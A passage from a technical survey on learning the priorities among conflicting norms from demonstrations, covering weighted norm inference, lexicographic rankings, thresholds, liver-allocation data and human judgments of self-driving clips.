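The first sum is how much the demonstrator's actions violate each norm, and the second is how much the current weights predict they will. A norm's weight goes down if she violates it more than predicted and up if she violates it less.

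Suppose the driver behind the cyclist always crosses the line. The model at $\beta=1$ predicted that she would spend 2.66 seconds over it on average, but she spent 4, so the line norm's weight is too high. The model also predicted 0.37 minutes of lateness and 0.07 meters of missing clearance, and she had neither. If we ignore the requirement that weights add up to one, a step of size 0.1 lowers the line weight from 0.5 to 0.37, raises the progress weight from 2 to 2.04 and raises the clearance weight from 5 to 5.01. The predicted share of crossings rises from 67% to 78%. If the recordings contain only such crossings, further steps push the line weight to zero. A driver who cares a little about the line, but never enough to change what she does, then gets the same line weight as one who doesn't care at all.

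The formula is approximate because the violation costs $v_w$ also depend on the weights. If the weights change enough, the agent switches to a different plan with different violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz ignore this dependence and report that the approximation works well in practice.

A mathematical result in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) explains why it should. Neu and Szepesvári studied the same kind of smoothed policy, with rewards in place of norms. They proved that, for almost all parameter values, one can compute the gradient of the optimal values by holding the optimal plan fixed. The result also applies to the norm planner, which solves a discounted decision process with costs that are linear in the weights. A small change in the weights normally leaves the best plan and its violations unchanged, and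 the term that Kasenberg and Scheutz drop is then zero. The exceptions are weights at which the agent is exactly indifferent between two plans.

After each step, the learner moves the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to one, a procedure called projected gradient descent. Re-solving the planning problem after every adjustment would be slow, so the algorithm runs only one round of value iteration between steps, and the plan and the weights converge together.

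### A test on nine cells

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a three-by-three GridWorld, a standard toy environment. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is "good", and the middle-left cell, on the direct route to it, is "bad". The agent has two norms, "always be in the good cell" and "never be in the bad cell". It can move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. A move into a wall leaves it where it is.

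The agent's behavior depends on the ratio of the bad-cell weight to the good-cell weight. Below about 1.82, it walks straight through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around through the center of the grid, and between 9.5 and 14 it takes the longer route along the right-hand side, where a slip can't land it in the bad cell. Above 14, it gives up on the good cell because it has no action for standing still. It can stay there only by pushing against a wall, and about one push in fifteen sends it down into the bad cell.

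For each of these four regimes, Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one pair of weights and had their own planner produce ten episodes of ten steps. They gave the learner the two true norms and two distractors, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". They set $\beta$ to 150 and the step size to 0.00001, and stopped after 10,000 iterations if the values hadn't settled.

| Regime | True weights: always good, never bad | Recovered weights: always good, never bad | Recovered distractor weights: never good, always bad |
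|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Along the right side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In all four cases, the recovered weights fall in the right regime but don't match the true weights. In the first three, an agent planning with the recovered weights follows exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in a cell where the learner had never seen the demonstrator act. But the weights can still be far off. In the first case, the demonstrator weighted both norms equally, while the learner weighted reaching the good cell twice as heavily as the other norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected such mismatches because any weights within a regime produce the same behavior, and they note that more varied demonstrations would narrow down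 the weights.

In the fourth case, the learner's policy is wrong in some cells, and its weights reverse one of the demonstrator's preferences. The demonstrator gave a weight of 0.06 to being in the good cell, and the learner gave 0.066 to staying out of it. On another map, with the good cell far from anything bad, the demonstrator would walk to the good cell and stay there, while the learner would avoid it. This is a serious mistake, even though the weights are small, because the purpose of learning them is to use them in new conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused the error, and found that higher values gave better results but took longer to converge. Their explanation is plausible because the model's choices at a limited $\beta$ are less decisive than the planner's, and a false weight against the good cell may compensate for this.

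The near-zero distractor weights in the other cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each distractor is the exact opposite of a true norm. Let $g$ be the discounted time spent in the good cell and $T$ the discounted total time. "Always be in the good cell" has a violation cost of $T-g$, and "never be in the good cell" has a cost of $g$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_3$, the two together contribute

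$$w_1(T-g)+w_3\,g=w_1T-(w_1-w_3)\,g$$

Norms 1 and 3 are opposites, so only the difference $w_1-w_3$ affects behavior. Because the weights must add to one, putting weight on both makes the predicted choices less decisive, which fits a decisive demonstrator worse. So once the learner has found which of the two norms the demonstrator holds, the other's weight goes to about zero. Distractors that partly overlap with the true norms, such as "stay out of the center cell", would have been a harder test.

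The setting also favored the method, because the demonstrator was the same planner that the learner assumes, with the same way of counting violations and a known model of the grid. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether the weights would describe a person who plans imperfectly or measures violations differently. The planner also makes the method's running time exponential in the number of norms.

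### What the logic adds to inverse reinforcement learning

Much of the method is inverse reinforcement learning described in different terms. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each trajectory has a list of feature counts, such as the number of steps in each kind of cell, and its reward is the weighted sum of those counts. A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The gradient for the weights is the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and the counts expected under the current weights. If the features are violation costs, this is the same comparison that Kasenberg and Scheutz make, with the sign reversed because they minimize a cost.

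Maximum entropy learning models whole trajectories and uses how often each one occurs, while inverse norm conflict resolution compares actions state by state and counts an action once, no matter how often the demonstrator took it.

Both also have to deal with rewards that fit any behavior. Neu and Szepesvári point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, so it is always a solution if the learner only looks for a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal. Requiring the norm weights to add up to one excludes this solution.

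The more important difference is memory. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assigns rewards based on the current state and action, so the best policy it can learn ignores anything that happened earlier. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives the example of a care robot that should help a patient if, and only if, the patient's latest signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, and the state records only whether a signal came at that step. In the remaining 80% of steps, the robot has to remember the last signal.

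The norm planner demonstrated the right behavior in 30 trajectories of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned from them. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps. These errors were almost unavoidable because the robot can't tell a willing patient from an unwilling one without a fresh signal.

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that to add "current consent" to the state, designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past a norm depends on, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire past would work in principle, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice. An automaton built from the formula instead stores only what the norm requires.

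This reply is good when the norm is unknown but weaker for learning weights, because inverse norm conflict resolution starts with a list of norms, and so with the automata that track them. Anyone could give those product states and violation costs to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The logic makes the choice of states and features systematic, since a designer who writes a formula gets the necessary memory automatically. The GridWorld test doesn't test this advantage. All four of its norms have the form "always $p$", which requires no memory, so two plain features for the good and bad cells would have worked as well.

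Kasenberg and colleagues didn't show that their algorithm for inferring norms solves the consent problem either. It could find the consent rule in principle, but they say that searching for such a complex formula would take a long time. They also tested the reverse case, a demonstrator with random rewards and no norms, on 50 four-by-four grids. Agents that inferred norms from this demonstrator's behavior often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Explicit norms can therefore usefully describe behavior that no norm produced, so a good fit is not evidence that the demonstrator holds the norms.

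Later reward-based methods also include memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) works with reward machines, which are automata that change state as events occur and give rewards accordingly. It combines them with the environment in a product space much like the norm planner's.

### Later work

The largest input that the method takes as given is the list of candidate norms. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, the same two researchers had already learned formulas from behavior, but only one at a time. They searched for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a random agent would. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, planned to combine the two methods so that a learner would find several norms and their weights together.

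*A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) learns driving rules as well as their weights. Each rule pairs a condition with an expected action, such as approaching a stop sign and eventually stopping. The method learns only from correct demonstrations, which are useful for finding rules but less so for weighing them, because they contain few cases where a driver had to break one rule to keep another.

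Work on weights has moved toward comparisons between behaviors, as in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Karagulle and colleagues' 2025 paper on weighted signal temporal logic covers demonstrations, comparisons and rankings, but its experiments use only comparisons and rankings. For demonstrations, they propose choosing weights, within fixed limits, that maximize the total weighted robustness of the demonstrated trajectories. Little can be learned about priorities from this objective alone. If every demonstration satisfies the specification, raising a weight never lowers the total, so setting all the weights to the upper limit is always an optimal solution. Their formulation allows a penalty on the size of the weights, but any differences between the weights would then depend on that penalty. The objective also doesn't compare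 the demonstrations with what else the demonstrator could have done, and behavior in a conflict is informative because of that comparison.

Karagulle and colleagues' method is stronger computationally. Weighted robustness multiplies weights inside nested minimums and maximums, which makes the best weights hard to find. The researchers take logarithms, which turns the products into sums, and remove the parts of the formula that can't affect the result. A standard solver can then search for the best weights overall, whereas gradient descent might stop at a local optimum.

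They tested it on Formula 1 results from Monza, training on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and testing on 2025. The specification combined five requirements covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. Among cars that started and finished, the learned weights ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the training races and 81.7% in the 2025 race. Picking the best of 10,000 random sets of weights averaged 86.7% and 82.5%, so the better optimization didn't help on the new race. With the other cars included, the learned weights ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both the training and test races, compared with 81.2% and 78.8% for random search.

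The weights depended on these choices. Starting position mattered most when the data excluded cars that failed to start or finish, and lap times mattered most when it included them. With those cars included, dropping the lap-time requirement raised training accuracy to 90.2% but cut test accuracy to 64.7%. A learner with an incomplete list of norms can therefore fit its training data better while predicting new cases less accurately. The weights also describe which factors are associated with finishing well, which isn't the same as anyone's priorities.

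The right weights may also not exist. In 2026, Karagulle and colleagues asked whether weighted signal temporal logic can produce every possible ranking of a set of behaviors. In their example, two requirements $x\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$ apply to four behaviors, with $(x,y)$ equal to (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). A behavior's score is the smaller of $w_1x$ and $w_2y$. They list seven of the 24 possible rankings as attainable, but checking the scores gives six, because two of the listed rankings would need $w_1/w_2$ to be both above and below 1, and the list omits one that does occur. No weights can rank both lopsided behaviors, the first and the last, above the two more balanced ones, so a learner could not represent someone who ranked them that way.

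Writing the same specification twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings attainable, since each copy gets its own weights. Joining the copies with "and" adds the same number of weights but makes no new rankings attainable. The original and the two doubled versions are logically equivalent, so a designer who cares only about what the norms require has no reason to prefer one, but the choice determines which priorities a learner can find.

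## How can a strict or partial ranking be learned instead of weights?

Learning a ranking is easy if the demonstrator never contradicts it. Each observed choice pairs an option the demonstrator took with one she rejected. The learner looks for a rule that no chosen option violates more than its rejected alternative, and puts that rule on top. It then discards every choice in which the rejected option violated that rule more, and repeats the search with the remaining rules and choices. If choices remain and no rule qualifies, no ranking fits all the observed choices.

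Three choices by the driver behind the cyclist show how this works. In the third, oncoming traffic rules out crossing the line.

| Choice | Rule she broke | Rule she kept by doing so |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross rather than wait | L | P |
| 2. Cross rather than pass close | L | C |
| 3. Wait rather than pass close | P | C |

L can't rank first because she broke it in choices 1 and 2, and P can't because she broke it in choice 3. C can, since she never broke it. C accounts for choices 2 and 3, which leaves only choice 1. She broke L but not P there, so P ranks second and the full ranking is C, P, L.

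If some ranking fits all the choices, the learner can take any qualifying rule and still find a ranking that fits. The original ranking still fits if that rule is moved to the top, because the rule decides no choice wrongly and the other rules decide the remaining choices in the same order as before.

Without choice 3, both C and P qualify in the first round. A learner that stopped at the first ranking it found would report an arbitrary order for them. To get a partial ranking, as in a rulebook, it should keep only the relations shared by every ranking that fits the choices. It can test whether C must outrank P by adding an imaginary choice in which she breaks C to keep P, then running the procedure again. If no ranking fits, C must rank above P to fit the real choices.

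### When no ranking fits every choice

The procedure fails for the earlier driver who waits when the delay is half a minute but crosses when it is a minute and a half, because she breaks each of P and L once to keep the other. She may still be consistent if she is trading the two rules off by weight.

With real data, the natural goal is to find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest choices. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that this is computationally hard. Their problem comes from psychology, where researchers study how people compare two objects by checking yes/no cues in a fixed order. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger might first ask whether only one has a team in the national soccer league, then whether only one is a state capital. If each cue records whether an option keeps a rule, this procedure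 chooses by a lexicographic ranking of the rules.

The input to the exact problem is a number $k$ and a list of pairs of objects, with one object in each pair marked as ranking at least as high as the other. The problem is to decide whether some order of the cues gets at most $k$ pairs wrong. Schmitt and Martignon showed that this is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

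The problem stays NP-complete even if each option breaks at most two rules and all the choices fit a single order of the options from worst to best. Inconsistent choices are therefore not the only source of difficulty, because a person can rank every option coherently in an order that no ranking of the rules reproduces.

If each option breaks only one rule, as in the cyclist example, every choice directly places one rule above another. The problem is still NP-complete in general, because the choices may form cycles, such as C over P, P over L and L over C. Without cycles, a simple sorting algorithm finds a perfect ranking in linear time.

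Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ranking whose number of errors is within a constant factor of the minimum. Schmitt and Martignon also analyzed a greedy version of the procedure that tolerates errors. It picks the rule that gets the fewest choices wrong, discards the choices that rule decides, and repeats. With $n$ rules, it makes at most $n$ times the minimum number of errors, so it finds a perfect ranking if there is one. But in their example with six rules and six choices, it gets all six choices wrong, while the best ranking gets two wrong.

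These are worst cases, and short lists of rules are manageable. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) mentions an exact dynamic program that takes exponential time but can solve small problems. The errors a rule adds depend on which rules rank above it, not on their order, so such a program can work through subsets of rules instead of full orders. nuTonomy's 15 rules have about 1.3 trillion possible orders but only 32,768 subsets. With 200 rules, there are too many subsets to work through, so a learner has to settle for local improvements, such as swapping groups of rules.

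Ranking each rule by how often the driver sides with it when it makes a difference can give the wrong order. Psychologists call this share the validity of a cue, and "take-the-best", a well-known model of human judgment, orders cues by it. Schmitt and Martignon give an example with three cues and four pairs where this order makes an error although a perfect order exists. The cue that belongs third has a validity of 2/3. The cue that belongs second has a validity of only 1/2, but both of its errors occur in pairs that the top cue has already decided. Similarly, a driver who often crosses the line to give cyclists room may still rank the line above progress.

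### Voting among the rankings that fit

When data are sparse, many rankings usually fit them. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) object in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* that earlier algorithms commit to one "best guess". Their method instead decides each new comparison by a vote among a collection of rankings consistent with the data, and it outperformed the existing algorithms in their experiments.

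Voting has a drawback when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the learner has seen only choice 1, crossing rather than waiting. Three rankings fit: C, P, L; P, C, L; and P, L, C. Two of the three put P above C, so if oncoming traffic now rules out crossing, a learner that follows the majority would squeeze past the cyclist, even though the driver has given no evidence about clearance. P wins because it must rank above L, which puts it first in two of the three rankings. The two-to-one vote measures confidence only if all the rankings were equally plausible beforehand, and few people would consider them so when one of the rules protects cyclists.

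### Rankings with thresholds

A strict ranking lets the smallest difference on a high norm override all the norms below it. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, relax this by ignoring differences below a threshold set for each level. They also allow for noise at each level.

Their model uses rewards, but it works the same way with violation scores. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much more option $b$ violates norm $i$ than option $a$ does. The probabilities that $a$ is significantly better on that norm, significantly worse, or not significantly different are

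$$p_i^{+}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\Delta_i-\varepsilon_i)}},\qquad p_i^{-}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(-\Delta_i-\varepsilon_i)}},\qquad p_i^{0}=1-p_i^{+}-p_i^{-}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold and $\alpha_i$ sets how closely choices follow the scores, like $\beta$ in the logistic choice model. A norm matters only if all the norms above it show no significant difference:

$$\Pr(a\text{ over }b)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^{+}\prod_{j<i}p_j^{0}$$

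With a single norm and a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary logistic model.

With thresholds, a ranking can explain the driver who waits for half a minute but not for a minute and a half. Suppose P ranks above L and has a threshold of one minute. A half-minute delay is below the threshold, so the choice depends on L and she waits, but a delay of a minute and a half exceeds it, so she crosses. With $\alpha=4$ for both norms and a threshold of one second for L, she crosses 12% of the time when the delay is half a minute and 88% when it is a minute and a half.

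Hüyük and colleagues fit the model by gradient descent, learning the thresholds and reward functions together to maximize the probability of the observed choices. The same fit determines the order of priority, because the learner can put any reward function at any level. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best fit, and the results below vary considerably between runs.

Thresholds also have a cost, because small differences can add up to a large one. Suppose the driver has three options:

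| Option | Delay (minutes) | Time over the line (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 |
| D | 1.2 | 0 |

With a one-minute threshold on delay, she prefers B to A and D to B, because the delays in each pair differ by less than the threshold and L determines her preference. But she prefers A to D, because their delays differ by 1.2 minutes, which is over the threshold. For each option she prefers another, so a planner has no best option to choose. Hüyük and colleagues note that their model allows such cycles, and take this as evidence that a single reward function can't replace the model. They report that all three probabilities in their own example are above one half. Their equations give about 0.48 for two of them, but the cycle still holds because the opposite preference has a probability of only 0.42.

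### Cancer treatment and liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, which shrinks the tumor but lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep the average count above five, and their second was to minimize the tumor. The researchers generated 1,000 courses of treatment, drew 1,000 pairs from them, and used their own choice model to decide which course in each pair a clinician would prefer.

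On 1,000 new comparisons, the learned two-level model predicted the preference correctly 92.4% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a single reward function learned from the same comparisons and 88.1% for one learned from the treatment records alone. This advantage is unsurprising, since a model of the same form produced the data. The two-level model's average error in estimating the preference probabilities was about half that of the single reward function (0.103 against 0.214), but its error had a spread of 0.089 over five runs.

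When the researchers generated the preferences from a weighted sum instead, the two-level model predicted 96.9% of them correctly and the single reward function 97.0%, so the extra level barely reduced accuracy when it wasn't needed.

The second application used records of liver transplants in the United States. Hüyük and colleagues counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else on the waiting list. With 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs from 2019, this gave 2,450,718 comparisons. They described each patient by need, based on estimated survival without a transplant, and by benefit, the estimated number of days the organ would add to the patient's life.

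A single reward function gave need a weight of 0.0137 per day and benefit 0.0086, so one day of need offset about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences were. The two-level model considered need first, with almost no weight on benefit at that level, and benefit second. Dividing its thresholds by its weights gives a simple interpretation in which a difference of more than about 64 days of need decides the choice, and otherwise a difference of more than about 34 days of benefit does.

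The fitted model is less strict than Hüyük and colleagues' conclusion that a need gap of more than 65 days guarantees the needier patient the organ, however much the other patient would benefit. At a gap of 65 days, need decides the allocation in the needier patient's favor with a probability of only about one half, and at 100 days with a probability of 62%. Even at 100 days, then, the needier patient loses the organ 38% of the time if the other would benefit far more.

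The order is plausible because it matches how allocation works. The system offers organs to patients according to how sick they are, and clinicians may then decline an offer to wait for a more suitable organ. But this means the ranking describes a procedure with several decision-makers. A surgeon who cared mainly about benefit could work within this system and produce the same records.

To check how many levels are worth learning, the researchers also simulated an agent with ten reward functions and fitted models with one to ten levels. The error fell sharply up to three levels and stopped falling after seven. The bottom of a long ranking is hard to learn even when the top is clear, because the lowest levels matter only if all the higher ones tie. In the simulation, their effect was too small to distinguish from the noise.

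### Rankings that depend on the situation

A driver may rank clearance above staying in her lane on a dry road but reverse that order on ice. *Learning Conditionally Lexicographic Preference Relations* (Booth et al., 2010) allows for such changes. According to Hüyük and colleagues, the method learns a tree instead of a list, and the order of the lower attributes can depend on the higher ones. In the driving example, the road surface would be at the top of the tree. It is the same for all her options, so it doesn't favor any of them, but it determines which ranking applies.

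Hüyük and colleagues tried something similar with simulated patients, for whom the priority of shrinking the tumor over avoiding side effects changed at around age 40. They specified in advance that age was the relevant factor, then used their method to estimate at what age the priority changed and how sharply.

Choosing that factor is the difficult part, because a tree with enough branches can explain almost any contradiction. If a driver waits on Monday and crosses on Tuesday, a tree that splits on the day of the week fits her choices perfectly. Each split also leaves fewer choices to learn from in each branch.

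Sometimes an exception within a rule can replace a ranking. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025), the framework for learning driving rules from correct demonstrations, gives the example of a car that may exceed the speed limit to overtake safely. The learned formulas can include this condition. A driver who speeds up to overtake safely then breaks no rule, so there is no conflict for a ranking to resolve.

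### Performance graphs

The methods described so far need to know what the demonstrator rejected. In *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) try to learn a partial ranking from demonstrations alone. Their earlier system, from *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), scores demonstrations against STL formulas and trains a robot on the resulting rewards, but users had to supply the priorities among the formulas. The new algorithm, PeGLearn, replaces that step.

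The method first computes how robustly each demonstration satisfies each formula, rescaling the scores so that speeds and angles are comparable. For each demonstration, it draws an arrow from one formula to another if the first scores higher by at least a threshold $\epsilon$, and labels the arrow with the difference. It then averages each arrow's label over all demonstrations. If two formulas have arrows in both directions, it subtracts the smaller label from the larger and keeps the larger arrow, labeled with the result, if that result is at least $\epsilon$. The final graph has no cycles and may leave some pairs unranked.

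Finally, each formula $\varphi$ gets a weight equal to the number of formulas minus the number ranked above it:

$$w(\varphi)=|\Phi|-|\mathrm{ancestor}(\varphi)|$$

Three formulas in a chain get weights of 3, 2 and 1. These weights don't enforce a strict ranking, even for rules that a driver either keeps or breaks, because breaking the lower two counts as much as breaking the top one. Powers of two would avoid this.

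The graph is useful for training robots. Puranic and colleagues used 30 demonstrations, half of them failures, to learn rewards for a simulated industrial robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Robots trained on these rewards succeeded in 79% or 90% of trials, depending on the training algorithm, compared with 81% and 93% for robots trained on rewards designed by experts.

For the driving study, one of the researchers recorded 15 drives in the CARLA simulator. The rules were to stay near the center of the lane, keep to the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The drives formed three batches of five, each with its own driving style. The researchers recruited 146 people online, who each watched one batch and rated the driving on each rule.

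The researchers then compared the order of the rules in these ratings with PeGLearn's order. The average mismatch was 0.475, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Random orders had a mismatch of 0.660, and a method that combined clustering with a classifier did worse than random, at 0.724. PeGLearn's advantage over both was statistically significant, but its order still differed from people's in nearly half of the positions.

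A more basic problem is that PeGLearn, like the participants, judges how well the driver kept each rule, which isn't the same as her priorities. Suppose she spends a month on roads with heavy traffic and no cyclists. She is often late because of traffic she can't control, and she never has a reason to cross the line. PeGLearn would rank not crossing the line above making progress, though she would cross it as soon as she got stuck behind a cyclist. Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations reflect what the demonstrator intends and that at least one of them satisfies every formula. But a demonstration that satisfies every formula contains no conflict, and priorities show only when rules conflict.

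The same problem affects their analysis of surgeons. In an expert's ratings of eight surgeons, the experienced surgeons scored higher on overall performance, relative to care for tissue, than the intermediate ones did. They suggest that experienced surgeons optimize for performance while intermediate ones focus more on the tissue, but the difference could just as well reflect what each group is good at.

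### When to use a ranking and when to use weights

To use a strict ranking, we only need to know which option violates each norm more. The units of clearance don't matter, and we don't have to decide how many seconds over the line are as bad as a minute of delay. A ranking therefore suits norms that people treat as nearly absolute, and data that record only whether a driver kept each rule. Weights are better if the size of a violation changes what people do, or if many small violations can outweigh a large one.

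Thresholds offer a partial compromise between a strict ranking and weights. Each threshold is in the units of its own norm, so the learner still needs no exchange rate between norms. A threshold would stop a robot with a strict ranking from destroying its own parts to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of injury. But a robot that ignores each small risk separately will ignore them all, however many it creates.

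An observer can test which model fits by varying the size of the lower norm's violation. If a crossing lasts four seconds, the weights from the cyclist example and the ranking with a one-minute threshold both predict that the driver will switch from waiting to crossing at a delay of one minute. If it lasts 20 seconds, the weights predict that she will wait up to five minutes, while the ranking still predicts one. An observer can't distinguish the two models using only recordings in which every crossing lasts about four seconds.

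## What do human judgments of driving clips show about the priority of traffic rules?

Most of the tests so far used simulated demonstrators. To find out how people rank traffic rules, researchers have shown them pairs of driving clips and asked which drive is better. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues collected and published 40,560 such judgments. Most of the team worked at Motional, a self-driving car company.

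The researchers simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios, about six per scenario. Within a scenario, the other road users always move the same way and don't react to the car, so the clips differ only in how the car drives. The researchers recruited 65 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All the annotators reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs of clips. Together they compared 1,682 pairs of drives, picking the clip with the "more reasonable" driving, and each pair received about 24 judgments.

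The researchers also scored every drive on 14 rules covering collisions, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, speed, and staying on the road, on the correct side and in the lane. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% of drives broke none. The researchers picked scenarios to bring out trade-offs, so these numbers don't show how common conflicts are on real roads.

None of the 14 rules is about making progress, so for the driver behind the cyclist, the data could help rank keeping clearance against not crossing the center line, but not making progress against either. The clips also contain no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the weather is always sunny. Helou and colleagues add that annotators can hardly judge speed or comfort from a simulation, and sometimes couldn't tell from the clips whether the car had hit something.

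### Votes and labels

Helou and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each drive, then labeled the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the more reasonable one. Since all the labels in a scenario come from one list of scores, they can't form a cycle, even if the votes did. The labels also describe a pooled judgment, and pooling introduces other problems.

A label doesn't show how divided the annotators were. In 763 pairs (45%), more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive, while in 180 pairs the majority was 60% or less. The median annotator agreed with the labels on 84.1% of the pairs they judged.

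### An expert ranking against learned weights

Experts ranked the 14 rules in a rulebook without seeing the dataset. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranks highest. The experts left four pairs of rules unranked, including clearance on the left and clearance on the right. The rulebook could not order 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives, mostly because of these unranked rules but sometimes because neither drive broke any rule. For the pairs it could order, its order matched 78.9% of the labels.

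To get a figure for the whole dataset, Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, trained on the data, for the pairs that the rulebook left undecided. They compared this combination with models learned entirely from the data, which took as input the difference between the two drives' violation scores on each rule. One was logistic regression, the two-option logistic choice model described earlier, with one weight per rule, so its result shows how well weights perform on the same task as a ranking. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is more flexible but harder to interpret. The researchers tested the learned models on scenarios not in the training data.

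| Model | All pairs | Majority of 60% or less | Majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Overall, a ranking that experts wrote in advance predicted the labels about as well as weights fitted to the same kind of data. Their scores differed by 0.7 percentage points, less than the spread of either score across repeated tests (2.8 and 2.5 points).

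This doesn't prove that people hold such a ranking. Two models that are each right 79% of the time could still disagree on as many as 42% of the pairs if they make different mistakes. They could also agree just because a pair is easy to judge. When one drive ends in a crash and the other only drifts over a lane boundary, almost any sensible ranking or set of weights gives the same answer, so the pair doesn't help show which model is right.

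The pairs with near-unanimous votes are more informative, because divided opinion can't explain a model's errors on them. On these pairs, the rulebook did worse than logistic regression and the random forest. It got roughly 100 of the 763 pairs wrong, about twice as many as the random forest.

Weights also measure how close a decision is, which a strict ranking doesn't. The logistic regression's confidence correlated at 0.66 with how strongly the annotators agreed, although the model was trained only on the labels, not the vote counts. This fits the logistic choice model, but it isn't evidence for weights in particular, since the random forest's confidence correlated at 0.73.

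### What the errors revealed about the rules

Helou and colleagues looked at individual pairs to see why the rulebook and the annotators disagreed. The first row below shows a pair on which the two mostly agreed.

| What the rulebook preferred | Annotators who agreed |
|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle rather than a pedestrian | 29 of 34 |
| Changing lanes to stay farther from a pedestrian who is off the road | 0 of 14 |
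| Passing a pedestrian on the road with more room, but much faster | 1 of 34 |
| Coming far too close to a vehicle on the right rather than straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road | 0 of 14 |

In the first pair, the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome, although about 14% of the pairs in the dataset contain a collision. This is possibly because the collision scores rise with the severity of the impact, so with finite weights, a hard enough crash into a vehicle outweighs a lighter one into a pedestrian. The rulebook rules out this mistake, and Helou and colleagues say it is arguably better than even the random forest in this respect. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect how serious the mistake is, because it weights all 1,682 pairs equally.

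The second and third pairs suggest that the rules were badly drawn, but they provide little evidence about priorities. The annotators didn't seem to think that the car was too close to the pedestrian off the road, so the required distance was probably too large. When the pedestrian was on the road, they gave speed more weight than the rule did. Helou and colleagues had already made the required distance increase with the car's speed, and concluded that it should increase more steeply.

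A learner that could only reorder the rules would have misinterpreted both pairs. To fit the second pair, it might rank pedestrian clearance below staying in lane, and a car with that ranking would stay in its lane even when a pedestrian was in danger.

Other errors came from missing rules. In one pair, the drives differed in how the car treated pedestrians at a crosswalk, but the rulebook had no rule about yielding to them. The researchers also concluded that the rulebook needed rules about comfort.

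The last pair in the table is the only one that counts against the ranking itself. The rulebook puts driving on the correct side above clearance on the right, so staying on the correct side ranks above even a slight excursion onto the wrong side, however close the car comes to the other vehicle. All 14 annotators accepted the excursion. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data, much as Hüyük and colleagues' model does. Weighting the rules instead of ranking them would explain this one choice equally well.

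### Ranking groups of rules

Helou and colleagues tested a ranking that experts had written and left the search for the best-fitting ranking to future work. That search is large because 14 rules form 91 pairs, each of which can be ranked or left unranked. The 19 rules of *ScenicRules* form 171 pairs and allow more than $10^{35}$ partial orders.

*ScenicRules* reduces the number of possible rankings by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups, so that every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. Seven groups have only 5,040 strict orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. A user can also adapt the ranking with a single change, for example by moving progress above the road-compliance rules for an ambulance.

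For their test on the *Reasonable Crowd* data, the designers left out progress and passenger comfort because of the limits of the dataset. They ranked the remaining five groups as follows:

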